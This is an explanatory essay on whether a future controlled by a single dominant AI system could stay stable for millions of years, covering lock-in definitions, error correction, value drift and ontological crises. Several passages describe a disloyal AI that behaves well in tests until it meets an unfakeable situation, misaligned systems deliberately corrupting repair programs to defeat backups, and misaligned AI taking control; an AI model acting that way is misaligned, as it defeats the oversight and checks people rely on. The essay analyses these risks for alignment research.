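# How stable would a long-run future shaped by a single AI system be?

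## What is a future fixed by a single AI system?

A future fixed by a single AI system is a hypothetical outcome in which one advanced AI system, or an institution run by AI systems, gains control of civilisation and keeps pursuing the same goals for a very long time, from millions of years in cautious versions of the idea to trillions in bolder ones. If such an outcome is possible, whoever sets the system's goals determines much of what happens afterwards. Otherwise, the effects of most present choices (human extinction is the usual exception) may fade as the world keeps changing.

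The detailed literature is small and fairly recent. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he listed that stability claim among the weakest parts of his case, called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", and could link only to some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is a longer treatment of the claim. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do.

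### The basic terms

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a powerful enough superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach.

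A singleton is defined partly by its power to prevent any threat, so a regime that falls to a rebellion seems, in hindsight, never to have been one. This makes the concept awkward for a question about stability. The term *dominant AI system* avoids the problem by describing power at a given time. It means an AI system, or an institution run by AI systems, that has uncontested economic and military power and uses it to pursue stored goals. An example would be an AI administration that commands every army and most of the world's industry, and uses both to enforce a written constitution. The definition leaves open whether the administration still commands them a million years later.

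A feature of the world is *stable* if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues base this probability on the judgement of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one and knows far more than anyone alive, but who still has to treat the weather and the DNA of future people as random. Ordinary people can be unsure whether something is stable in this sense, and might say that an institution is 50 per cent likely to be very stable. Stability can also be partial. For example, a constitution may be stable against everything except a popular vote to change it.

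A *disruption* is an event that ends the system's control or changes the goals it pursues. The *hazard rate* is the probability per year that a disruption happens, given that none has happened yet. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural catastrophes carry about a 1 in 10,000 risk this century of ending humanity or permanently wrecking its civilisation, which is about one in a million per year. At a constant rate, humanity's chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a million years would be about 37 per cent. An AI system's rate would differ from that of humans, who need sunlight and crops.

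### Five pictures of the long-run future

Life on Earth could survive for millions of years, and life in space perhaps for trillions. Finnveden and colleagues set out five views of what happens to intelligent life in that time:

- Extinction: humanity almost certainly dies out within the next million years.
- Darwinian spread: intelligent life fills the stars, and selection quickly pushes it toward maximal reproduction.
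- Moral convergence: reflection reliably leads intelligent life to one particular "higher" goal, for instance the happiness of all creatures.
- Permanent unpredictability: at no point will anyone be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years.
- Contingent stability: it is possible to stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, but into many different shapes, so the outcome depends on what happens early on.

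The outcome is more or less settled already if extinction, Darwinian spread or moral convergence is right, and it will never be settled if permanent unpredictability is right. Finnveden and colleagues defend contingent stability, which implies that important features of the future are open now but could become fixed fairly soon, relative to trillions of years.

Of the four rivals, only permanent unpredictability directly rules out a civilisation settling down. A Darwinian future or a morally convergent one might be extremely stable, but it would look the same whoever became dominant first, so a dominant AI system's goals would make little difference in the end.

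If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it won't leave, then over enough years it will enter one. The chance could instead drop to almost nothing and stay there, but then something must be keeping it there, which is already a minimal kind of stability. This argument against permanent unpredictability seems right, but it doesn't show that the stability would come from an AI regime, since a galaxy divided forever among a thousand powers, none able to conquer another, would also satisfy it.

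If moral convergence is true, meaning that all minds that reflect for long enough arrive at similar values, then an institution that keeps doing philosophy can't stay attached to whatever goals it started with. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that, in that case, their claim that many different value systems can be stabilised would hold only for institutions that refuse to pursue some philosophical questions.

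### What the argument claims, and what it assumes

The case for contingent stability consists of three claims, all conditional on AGI:

1. People will be able to preserve highly detailed specifications of goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they will be able to build AGI-run institutions that, with high probability, pursue such goals competently and faithfully until something outside stops them or the goals themselves call for stopping.
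3. If the great majority of the world's powers, economic and military, backed the creation of such an institution and armed it against outside threats, it could keep to its agenda for millions of years at the least, and possibly for trillions.

The goals could be almost anything, such as civilisation always making its decisions democratically, nobody ever using certain weapons, everyone showing reverence to a particular religion, or the institution doing whatever some chosen group of people would have wanted.

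These claims are about feasibility, so a reader could accept all three and still expect that nobody will ever build such an institution. Finnveden and colleagues call something feasible if well-resourced actors who wanted stability could reasonably be expected to develop the technology for it, though not necessarily straight after AGI arrives. Someone defending a feasibility claim can also choose the most favourable regime, such as one that freezes science and philosophy rather than risk a change of mind. *AGI and Lock-in* only briefly discusses whether any real group would want that.

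Finnveden and colleagues think that the world's values might stabilise without much deliberate effort, even if few people wanted them to, under a combination of conditions they consider not very unlikely. People would no longer die of old age. Aligning AI systems with any chosen goal would be reliable and take few resources, and no goal would give its holders a competitive edge. Civilisation would also have reached *technological maturity*, a hypothetical state in which essentially every important technology has been invented, so no new invention could upset the balance of power.

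The claim of faithful pursuit also has a large exception, because it holds only "until an external source stops them". The claim about self-defence therefore matters most to whether the order would survive a changing world, and it has exceptions too. Finnveden and colleagues allow that alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, or a physical event on the scale of the universe could end even a well-defended institution.

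The argument assumes AI that can match or beat any given person at every task, on both quality and cost. It doesn't require superintelligence. Finnveden and colleagues add that AI able to do this for all cognitive tasks and all economically relevant robotic tasks would be enough, and that something weaker might be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a threshold for AGI that covers only non-physical work, namely performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of such tasks. A system could meet that threshold and still depend on people to run its power stations, which would give those people leverage over it.

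Forecasters do not think that present systems have reached this point. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 as the expected date of the "first general AI system", which means a system that passes a set of cognitive and robotic tests, not one that can do every human task. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in February 2025 the forecast on that question was mid-2030.

### When is a future locked in?

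*Lock-in* is a point after which the range of likely long-run outcomes for some important feature of the world is much narrower than before. Human extinction is one example. Another is many independent groups of space colonists leaving in different directions, if that makes global coordination permanently impossible. This definition is close to the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, but other writers use the word differently. The difference matters in cases such as a ruler, human or AI, who controls everything and could rewrite the world's laws at any time, but doesn't for a billion years.

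In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which can happen through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. He defines lock-in, in a passage Finnveden and colleagues quote, as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Whether a future meets this definition depends on whose options one counts, since a ruler can change anything even when the ruler's subjects can change nothing. If the ruler is an AI whose designers built it to reject certain changes, it is unclear whether it has the option of making them, because it has the physical means to order them but its goals guarantee that it won't. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the definition because such questions are so hard to answer.

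In their own definition, Finnveden and colleagues call a feature locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and only a much smaller set of possibilities has any non-trivial probability afterwards. Laws are therefore locked in if a well-informed observer would predict that they will stay as they are, even if the ruler could change them. Finnveden and colleagues admit the drawback that this definition doesn't distinguish a ruler who froze a hasty first guess from a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. There may also be no identifiable moment of lock-in, since a regime could extend its security gradually.

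The philosopher William MacAskill would rather drop the term "lock-in". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects to defining it as a state that society cannot escape, because he thinks a definition should capture powerful agents who, like the ruler, could change society but won't. He considers these among the central cases. He is also dissatisfied with defining it as a state that will very probably persist, because a civilisation in an endless cycle of boom and bust keeps changing but still has a narrow range of futures. He calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows, but points out that it sets no clear threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction, and so amounts to a high degree of what he calls *persistent path-dependence*. An effect has this property if it could easily not have occurred, can be expected to last for a meaningful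 fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future.

The unchanging ruler meets the first of these conditions if a rival could easily have won instead, and a billion-year reign plausibly meets the second. But the case fails the condition about expected value if nobody has any grounds for thinking this ruler's world better or worse than the rival's would have been, so a future can be fixed without meeting MacAskill's standard. A dictator who might later cede power or seriously reconsider, by contrast, leaves a wide range of futures open, so perhaps not much is locked in by the uncertainty standard. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill still counts the dictator's rise as persistently path-dependent, because dictators may well want to entrench themselves and face little pressure to hear opposing views.

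The uncertainty definition is the most useful for judging how stable a dominant AI system would be, because it depends on what will happen and not on what somebody could do. MacAskill's condition about expected value matters when the question is whether anyone can improve the outcome.

### How external changes could reach the system

An *external change* is any change outside the system's goals and stored design, such as a new fact, a technology, a natural event, a rival, or contact with aliens. Most external changes would disrupt nothing. The rest could cause disruption in one of three ways.

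Some threats to stability come from what the system learns. To pursue its goals in the real world, an AI system has to take in facts and revise its rules of thumb. This could cause *value drift*, a change in the goals it acts on that its earlier self would not have endorsed. Finnveden and colleagues point out that digital error correction can keep stored data and programs intact but can't prevent changes that come from processing correct data correctly. Concepts are a particular worry, because a system with the goal of protecting persons might discover something that casts doubt on its idea of what a person is.

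Other changes do physical damage. Examples include asteroids, supervolcanoes, failing hardware and the Sun, which will make the Earth uninhabitable within a few billion years. The standard protection is to keep copies of everything important in many distant places, so that only a worldwide event could destroy them all.

Threats can also come from other agents, such as rebels, hackers, rival AI systems and alien civilisations. Unlike an asteroid, these agents can look for the weakest point in a defence.

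The routes overlap. A new technology might change what the system believes, cause an accident, or arm an opponent, and a hacker is an agent who attacks through information. Sorting changes by route is still useful because a defence against one often fails against another. Keeping a thousand copies at separate sites would protect well against a volcano, but not against every copy learning the same fact and drawing the same conclusion from it. That would be a *correlated failure*, the loss of many copies or safeguards at once from a single cause. Finnveden and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, which would remove random drift but couldn't correct an error that most of the voters share. Defences can also work against each other. An institution that halted all research too early, in order to protect its goals, might never develop the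 means to leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

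## Could an AI system keep and carry out the same goals for millions of years?

A dominant AI system could most easily keep and carry out its goals in a world with no rivals, no catastrophes and no discoveries that unsettle those goals. Even there, it would have to keep an exact record of its goals and continue acting on that record while its hardware wore out many times. Finnveden and colleagues are confident in their argument that the record could be kept, and somewhat less certain that AI systems would continue to follow it. That ranking seems right, but the reassuring estimates of how reliably the record could be kept all assume that parts fail independently, and over very long periods this assumption matters more than anything else in the calculation.

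### How a digital record resists errors

A record degrades if nobody maintains it. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann calculated how fast this happens for a memory cell that rewrites its content every cycle, with a small probability ε of writing the opposite by mistake. If the cell starts out correct, the probability that it is correct after s cycles is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. With an error rate of one in a million, the probability is about 57 per cent after a million cycles. The probability keeps falling toward 50 per cent, where reading the cell is no better than tossing a coin.

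The simplest protection against errors is repetition, such as storing three copies of each bit and using the majority value. If each copy is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1 per cent this is about 0.03 per cent, and with five copies it drops to about 0.001 per cent. The error rate falls exponentially as copies are added, while the storage needed grows only in proportion to their number.

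Voting on its own only delays the problem, because some process also has to overwrite the outvoted copies before more errors occur. Gács (1986) points out in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* that information held anywhere in an unreliable machine decays, so it needs active maintenance.

Repetition is also wasteful. An error-correcting code does better by adding check digits that depend on many parts of the message. These digits are chosen so that any two valid messages differ in many places. A damaged message still resembles the original more closely than it resembles any other valid message, so a decoder can recover the original.

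In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon proved that a sender can make errors as rare as they like without adding ever more redundancy per bit. Under his noisy-channel theorem, every noisy channel has a definite capacity, and a suitable code can achieve this at any transmission rate below that capacity. In his example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and noise flips one in a hundred. This line can carry up to about 919 bits of real information a second with almost no errors. The overhead is about 9 per cent, whereas sending every bit three times adds 200 per cent and still leaves some errors.

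The gain comes from encoding digits together in long blocks, since the number of errors in a long block is much more predictable than whether any single digit will be corrupted. Shannon proved that good codes exist but did not construct one. Finnveden and colleagues note that the best codes today come close to his limit.

Storing a record is like sending a message to the future, so the theorem applies to storage too. But it covers a message that passes through noise once, and a record kept for a million years is continually exposed to new noise. The system therefore has to decode the record and write a fresh copy at regular intervals, using machinery that can itself fail.

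### Computing without letting errors build up

An AI system also has to run programs, and a mistake early in a long calculation can spoil everything after it. One remedy is to run each stage on several machines and pass on the most common answer. But the component that compares the answers can fail too, and the final answer can't be more reliable than the last component that handles it.

Von Neumann found that if the voting component errs more than one time in six, repeated voting eventually does no better than a coin toss, however good the inputs were. If it errs less often, the error rate settles at a stable level, for example around 10 per cent when the component errs 8 per cent of the time. He also proved that a whole network could keep its errors bounded in this way, but the proof required tripling the number of components with every additional step. By his count, a calculation 160 steps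 deep would need more components than there are electrons in the universe.

His better method, which he called multiplexing, never lets anything depend on a single line. Each signal travels on a bundle of N lines. The bundle counts as a "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its lines are on and as a "no" if at most 7 per cent are. After every operation, a restoring stage pushes the bundle back toward one extreme or the other. Von Neumann worked out the results for components that fail once in 200 operations:

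- With 1,000 lines, a protected operation malfunctions about 3 per cent of the time.
- With 10,000 lines, it malfunctions a few times in ten billion.
- With 20,000 lines, it malfunctions less than once in 10¹⁸.

Because the failure rate falls exponentially with N, a longer calculation needs only slightly thicker bundles. If every k extra lines halve the chance of failure, each operation fails with probability roughly 2^(−N/k), and the chance that at least one of w operations fails is at most about w × 2^(−N/k). Keeping that total at an acceptable level δ requires N = k log₂(w/δ). The whole calculation then uses on the order of w log w operations, where a perfect machine would need w. On von Neumann's figures, with the total risk held at 1 per cent, making a calculation a billion times longer, from a billion operations to a billion billion, would raise the bundle from about 12,000 lines to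 about 22,000, which is less than double.

Later work mostly improves on this. In the abstract of *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, Pippenger (1985) reports that a logarithmic factor of redundancy is enough for every function, and a constant factor is enough for almost all functions. However, *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks with Noisy Gates* (1990) proves that the logarithmic factor is necessary for computing parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of ones).

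A more awkward problem is that von Neumann had to assume the intricate wiring between his components never failed. Gács objects that longer wires are less reliable in practice, and that such circuits don't fit into three-dimensional space with wires of constant length. He designed a line of simple identical machines that repairs its own organisation as it runs, even though each machine is connected only to its neighbours and can err at every step. Simple local voting seems unable to do this even for a single stored bit, because several neighbouring machines that go wrong together outvote the correct ones around them.

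Gács also gives a limit that applies to every design of this type. A memory of n unreliable cells can't keep even one bit for longer than a time exponential in n. No finite memory that errs at random can therefore last forever, but the limit grows exponentially with size, so it still allows a large enough memory to last a billion years. Ordinary hardware is also far more reliable than the parts in von Neumann's example, and Finnveden and colleagues note that engineers seldom bother with error-correcting computation. Random hardware errors are very unlikely to end a dominant AI system.

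### Ten copies and one shared cause

A fire or an earthquake can destroy all the data at a site at once, and error-correcting codes stored there can't recover it. The system therefore needs copies at distant sites and a replacement for any copy that fails.

Suppose a system has ten copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given year, and repair crews restore the full set at the end of each year. If failures are independent, all ten fail in the same year with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The chance of losing every copy at some point in a billion years is then about one in a hundred billion. Without repairs, the chance that any of the ten copies would remain after just a thousand years is about 1 in 2,300.

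Suppose a single cause could also destroy all ten copies together, with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per year, or once in a hundred million years on average. Over a billion years, it would be expected to happen about ten times, and the chance of avoiding it throughout would be about 1 in 22,000. Ten more copies would cut the risk from independent failures from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻³¹ but would not reduce the risk from the shared cause.

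Correlated failure is therefore the risk that matters, and its importance depends on the timescale. The same shared cause has only a 1 per cent chance of occurring within a million years, so an arrangement could be likely to last a million years but very unlikely to last a billion.

Some shared causes are physical, such as an asteroid large enough to affect every site. Others would come from inside the system. The repair program touches every copy, so a flaw in it could damage them all. Finnveden and colleagues argue that events big enough to defeat error correction are rare and tend to be noticeable, either because something visible happens or because the system malfunctions straight away. This is convincing for fires and dropped computers, but less convincing for a repair program that writes the same slightly wrong version to every site, because the copies would still match.

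Designers could use several independently written repair programs, or stagger repairs so that a bad batch never reaches every site at once. These measures should make shared failures rarer, but it would be very hard to show that they were rare enough. After a century without a shared failure, designers could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about 3 per cent per year. No realistic track record could establish a rate like 10⁻⁸ per year, so confidence in such a figure would have to come from understanding the possible causes.

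Von Neumann called it unrealistic to assume, as his own model did, that a component's failure rate is constant, because the rate may change with the component's history and the conditions around it. He also warned that when signals loop back to the part they came from, errors can become strongly correlated, so that a machine in effect retains its mistakes and perpetuates them.

The best-known estimate of how much extra data very long storage would require also assumes that errors are independent. In the comments on *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much redundancy a petabyte of data would need to keep the chance of an error over a billion years below 1 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues link to a reply that assumes an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. The reply proposes storing every bit five times and resetting each group of five to its majority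 value once a day. A group then goes wrong only if at least three of its bits flip on the same day, and the chance of that happening anywhere in the petabyte over a billion years is about 1 in 10,000.

To cover larger accidents, the reply adds five complete copies at different places. It assumes that each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of being lost per day and that a lost copy is replaced within a day. The probability that at least one copy survives throughout is then about 99.96 per cent. Each copy takes five times the original storage, so the five together take 25 times as much. The scheme also needs a working civilisation to supply electricity and new hardware, since an unserviced drive will eventually lose its magnetism regardless of the code on it.

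The reader then wondered whether giving up 24/25 of its storage might leave a civilisation weaker than its competitors, or whether a civilisation without competitors might accept some risk of drift in return for more capacity. The reply was that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would need this much protection. That seems right, and a system that commands most of the world's industry could easily spare the storage. The storage estimate does not account for anything that affects all five sites on the same day.

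### Storing a goal as a mind

A perfectly preserved text may still be useless if nobody can tell how it applies. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible. Its writers influenced later ages far more than people who lived before writing did, but they didn't record enough for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies created. An AI system whose constitution required it to "preserve democracy" would have the same problem. It might have to decide whether a vote is democratic if some of the voters are copies of one another, and no rulebook could settle every such question in advance.

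They propose storing a mind that can judge new cases. One option is a whole-brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain, which the institution could consult on any question. Another is an AI system that has talked at length with the institution's founders about what they mean and how their principles apply to a wide range of odd cases. It could also store a great deal of data about the founders to help it predict what they would have said. Either mind is a digital file, so the error correction described above protects it as well as it protects a text.

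Emulations look like the more direct way to preserve human values, but they have two drawbacks. People want some things for themselves, so copies of one person might come into conflict as each pursues its own happiness. People's values also shift for reasons unrelated to the goal. Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AI systems to arrive earlier than emulations and to give their makers more control over the goal.

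Storing a mind doesn't preserve a goal in quite the way that storing a text preserves its words. The file fixes how the judge will respond to each possible description of a case, including cases its makers never considered. If the makers misunderstood what they had built, the institution would preserve their mistake just as reliably. Anyone consulting the judge must also tell it about the world, and their choice of what to tell it can affect the verdict.

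### Restarting, polling and checking

The more an AI system has done and learned since its makers last checked it, the more chances its goals have had to drift. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest giving the least power to systems with long histories and the most to systems that have barely changed. An institution could take such precautions without knowing whether learning would in fact change an AI system's goals.

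Restarting is the most basic precaution. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts the judge from its original file and tells it only what it needs to know for that case. Systems that do routine work can go back to a tested state as often as their work allows. Some of this would raise serious ethical problems if the systems were minds that could be harmed. A system that loses its memory at each restart also can't run a long research project if it is restarted often. For such projects, Finnveden and colleagues propose requiring copies with less exposure to the material to approve each new idea or design. These supervisors might not be able to tell whether every step was right, but they could block anything catastrophic.

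For important decisions, the institution could start many copies of the judge and give each a different summary of the case, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. If the verdict depended on which argument came first, that would suggest something irrelevant was influencing it. The copies could also discuss their disagreements and advise on how to brief further copies.

The arithmetic of polling is the same as for storage. If each of eleven copies independently misjudges 10 per cent of cases, a majority will be wrong in about 3 cases in 10,000. But the copies all come from one file, so if 1 case in 100 triggers a flaw in that file, every copy will probably get it wrong, and adding copies won't bring the error rate much below 1 per cent. Varying the summaries exposes flaws that depend on how a case is presented, but flaws in the judge itself would remain. Using judges of different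 designs would help with those, but it would also create more real disagreement about what the goal means.

The institution must also decide who interprets the goal. It could let every AI system interpret the goal for itself, or it could appoint a central group of judges and require everyone else to do what the judges would want. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour central interpretation for complex goals. The institution could then devote substantial resources to getting the answers right, and a system facing an unfamiliar case would ask the judges instead of guessing. Separate interpretations might slowly diverge until parts of the institution were in conflict. Central interpretation makes this less likely, but it creates a single point of failure, so a shared error would be more damaging. Finnveden and colleagues would reduce that risk by having several interpreters settle their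 differences before anyone acts on the result.

Checking is most important when the institution wants to replace its AI systems. Testers could observe how a candidate behaves in many simulated situations, especially high-stakes ones. If the testers are at least as capable as the candidate, they should be able to spot any clue it could use to recognize the simulation. A candidate slightly more capable than the testers is harder to test, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several testers with more computing power examine each of its decisions.

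Some situations are easy to recognise but practically impossible to fake, so a disloyal system could in principle behave well until it met one. The proposed remedies are to supervise any system that meets an unprecedented situation, and to read its internal computations for signs of what it intends. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit large resources could eventually build AI systems transparent enough for this, though they acknowledge significant uncertainty. They also think an institution could more likely than not practically eliminate any source of internal drift it wanted to, which is fairly modest confidence for something that has to work for millions of years.

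### The alignment assumption

All these precautions depend on someone first solving the *alignment problem*, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues count a system as aligned with an institution's goals if it is at least as good at achieving them as an exceptionally competent and motivated person, and if its failures are always accidents and never deliberate attempts to undermine the institution.

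Redundancy depends on alignment because it works best against accidental mistakes. These are mostly independent of one another, so backups and second opinions can catch them. A system working against the institution would choose errors that coincide across copies, for instance by corrupting the repair program first. With enough such systems in the right places, ten copies would offer little more protection than one.

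Finnveden and colleagues give three reasons why the problem should be easier here than it usually is:

- Human-level AI is enough, so nobody has to align a system far more capable than its overseers.
- A dominant institution can forbid unaligned AI systems, so its own systems don't have to compete with them. It can afford slow and expensive methods, such as studying one system's cognition at great length.
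- The match between the system's values and its makers' needn't be perfect. An AI system charged with preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction could differ from its makers on borderline cases and still stop every flagrant one.

They also point out that an imperfect transfer of goals to an AI system might happen only once, whereas human institutions must pass their goals on to each new generation. If each generation had just a 1 per cent chance of abandoning a goal, the chance of it lasting a hundred generations would be about 37 per cent. For all these reasons, they think this simpler version of the problem is likely to be solvable with enough time and investment.

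The argument about competition is probably the most important of the three, but it is weaker than it looks because someone has to build the AI systems that make an institution dominant before the institution can take its time. If most of the world's powers agreed to set up the institution before anyone had deployed AGI widely, they could also agree to wait until they understood AGI. If the winner of a race became dominant instead, the makers of the AI system in control would have aligned it in a hurry, and it might not let them try again. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no time left to solve the alignment problem after AGI is widely deployed.

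They also say that people know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI systems than about predicting and controlling other people, and that the alignment problem is unsolved, which is still true in late 2026. Their claim about what well-resourced actors could eventually achieve is therefore a forecast about research, though the lack of a solution today doesn't refute it. The results on error correction are theorems, but nothing comparable exists for keeping an AI system loyal.

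A dominant AI system might still emerge if alignment isn't solved. Finnveden and colleagues think the more likely result is that misaligned AI systems end up in charge, but they don't discuss whether a stable order could follow. Such a system would want its successors to share its goals, so it would face an alignment problem of its own. It might understand its own design better than any human does, but its handovers would have to be just as reliable. If it adopted a new design once a century, it would make 10,000 handovers in a million years. To keep the total risk of losing its goals near 1 per cent, the chance of failure at each handover would have to be about one in a million.

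The easiest way to meet that standard is to stop changing the design. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. A system that never upgraded itself would avoid the risk of a bad successor, but it would keep any flaws it started with.

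## What happens to its goals when the world, or its understanding of it, changes?

Even a system that never upgrades its design has to keep learning, for example which dams are cracking, what a new machine can do and what the people it governs now want. Error correction can't protect its goals from the effects of this learning, because it restores stored information to an earlier state, and learning is supposed to change that information.

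Suppose an AI administration must protect a forest. It learns that small controlled fires prevent large ones, so it forms a habit of approving them. The habit works well for centuries, and the administration stops revisiting the reason for it. Eventually it approves fires that clear land for power stations. Every report it read was true, and each approval differed only slightly from the one before.

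Finnveden and colleagues compare changes in an AI system's goals with changes in people's values, which can result from hunger and other bodily conditions, age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. An AI system needn't have a body that starves or ages, and developers who understood how training forms its goals might be able to make it immune to social pressure. But it would still have to take in new information.

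### Separate and distributed goals

How much learning threatens a system's goal depends on how the system stores it. In one possible design, the goal is a separate component, such as a *utility function*, which scores every possible outcome. Learning changes the system's beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes, but does not change the scores. Keeping the goal stable would then mostly require keeping one file intact, and precautions such as restarting and polling copies would add little.

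Human values seem to be a distributed combination of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, as Finnveden and colleagues describe them. If an AI system's values are like this, they aren't stored in a separate file that could be protected, and anything the system learns might shift them slightly. Such drift could still be extremely rare, but it is hard to be confident of that.

A system with a separate goal might also decide to edit it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) defines ways of valuing the future under which every optimal agent essentially leaves itself unmodified. It also warns that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build agents that value the future in one of two faulty ways. If an agent uses its new goal to judge a future in which its goal has changed, it has a reason to adopt one that is very easy to satisfy,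 whereas if it uses its present goal, the change will usually look like a loss.

An AI that would normally preserve its goals may sometimes have reason to change them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To form an alliance that both can trust, each rewrites its goal to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Each gains from the deal by the standard of its original goal. A dominant AI system would have little need for such bargains while it had no equals, so this is mainly a risk before it becomes dominant, or if it later meets an equally strong power.

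Storing the goal in a separate file probably protects it less than one might expect. The part of the system that interprets the file and acts on it still learns, so its interpretation could change. The goal also refers to things in the world, such as people, votes or forests, and the system may discover that the world doesn't contain quite the things its designers had in mind.

### When the goal's terms no longer fit

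The standard treatment of this problem is Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what the world contains and how it behaves. An *ontological crisis* occurs when the agent replaces that model and its goal, defined in terms of the old one, may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc's example is an agent whose model is based on classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all.

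One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as receiving a high reward signal, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent want it to change the world. The signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent might manipulate it.

De Blanc himself proposes translating the goal. Each model is a finite list of states, with probabilities for where each action leads and what the agent then observes. He looks for one translation, φ, from the new model's states to the old model's, and another in the opposite direction. A good pair lets each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by using the new model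 directly. The two models should also predict similar observations.

A computer program starts with random translations between the old and new states and adjusts them to reduce the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If U is the utility function on the old states and φ translates new states into old ones, the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)), or the average of U if φ spreads s over several old states.

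De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The third column below shows the values given by the best translation from ten runs of the program, and the last column shows the values the same translation gives for a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

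| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over exactly. The other goal is less clear, because "one step from the left end" and "two steps from the right end" were the same place in the old corridor but are different places in the new one. The translation gives full value to the first (place 2) and half value to the second (place 3), so the agent would choose place 3 if it could reach it for certain but could reach place 2 only 40 per cent of the time. Whether that choice goes against the original goal depends on which description the designers meant, which they never had to specify.

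A change in an AI's model of the world generally seems to do no harm to its goals when something in the new model plays the same role as the old concept. Physicists, for example, found a use for temperature in quantum physics. The change seems to cause trouble when several things share the old role. Voters who are copies of one another are an example, because once someone can copy a mind, "one person" and "one continuous stream of memories" no longer refer to the same things.

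Further errors could build up if a system translated its goal from each model of the world to the next. When de Blanc's program translates the old corridor into the new one and back, the two end places return to themselves almost exactly, but each middle place does so only about 85 per cent of the time. The system could limit such losses by keeping its first model and always translating from that, although a million-year-old model of the world might be very hard to match with the current one.

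De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change. The program found several solutions depending on where it started, so copies of a system that ran it separately could disagree about their goal unless they compared results. The 2011 method is best read as showing that translation is possible in simple cases.

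Storing the goal as a mind that can judge new cases doesn't avoid the problem, because the judge must learn about the new world before it can rule on it. The institution then needs to distinguish a judge that has drifted from one that has reacted sensibly to the facts. Polling copies of the judge can reveal whether its verdict depends on the order of the arguments. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest being suspicious if the new verdict plainly contradicts what the original judge said, or if a less informed copy, given an honest summary of the verdict, is confident that the verdict breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken.

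This last test could give false alarms. A person from 1500 who heard an honest summary of modern views on usury or religious tolerance might be sure somebody had broken an inviolable rule, and a defender of those views would reply that the person didn't yet know enough. The test favours the values of the less informed judge, which helps stability whether or not the change of mind was a mistake.

### Trusting a successor

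A system that replaces itself with a new design needs some reason to trust the replacement. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent that relies on logical proof could approve a successor, which would approve another, and so on without end. LessWrong's short reference entry *Tiling Agents* calls this an agent "tiling itself". Here, trusting a successor means formally proving that whatever it concludes will be true.

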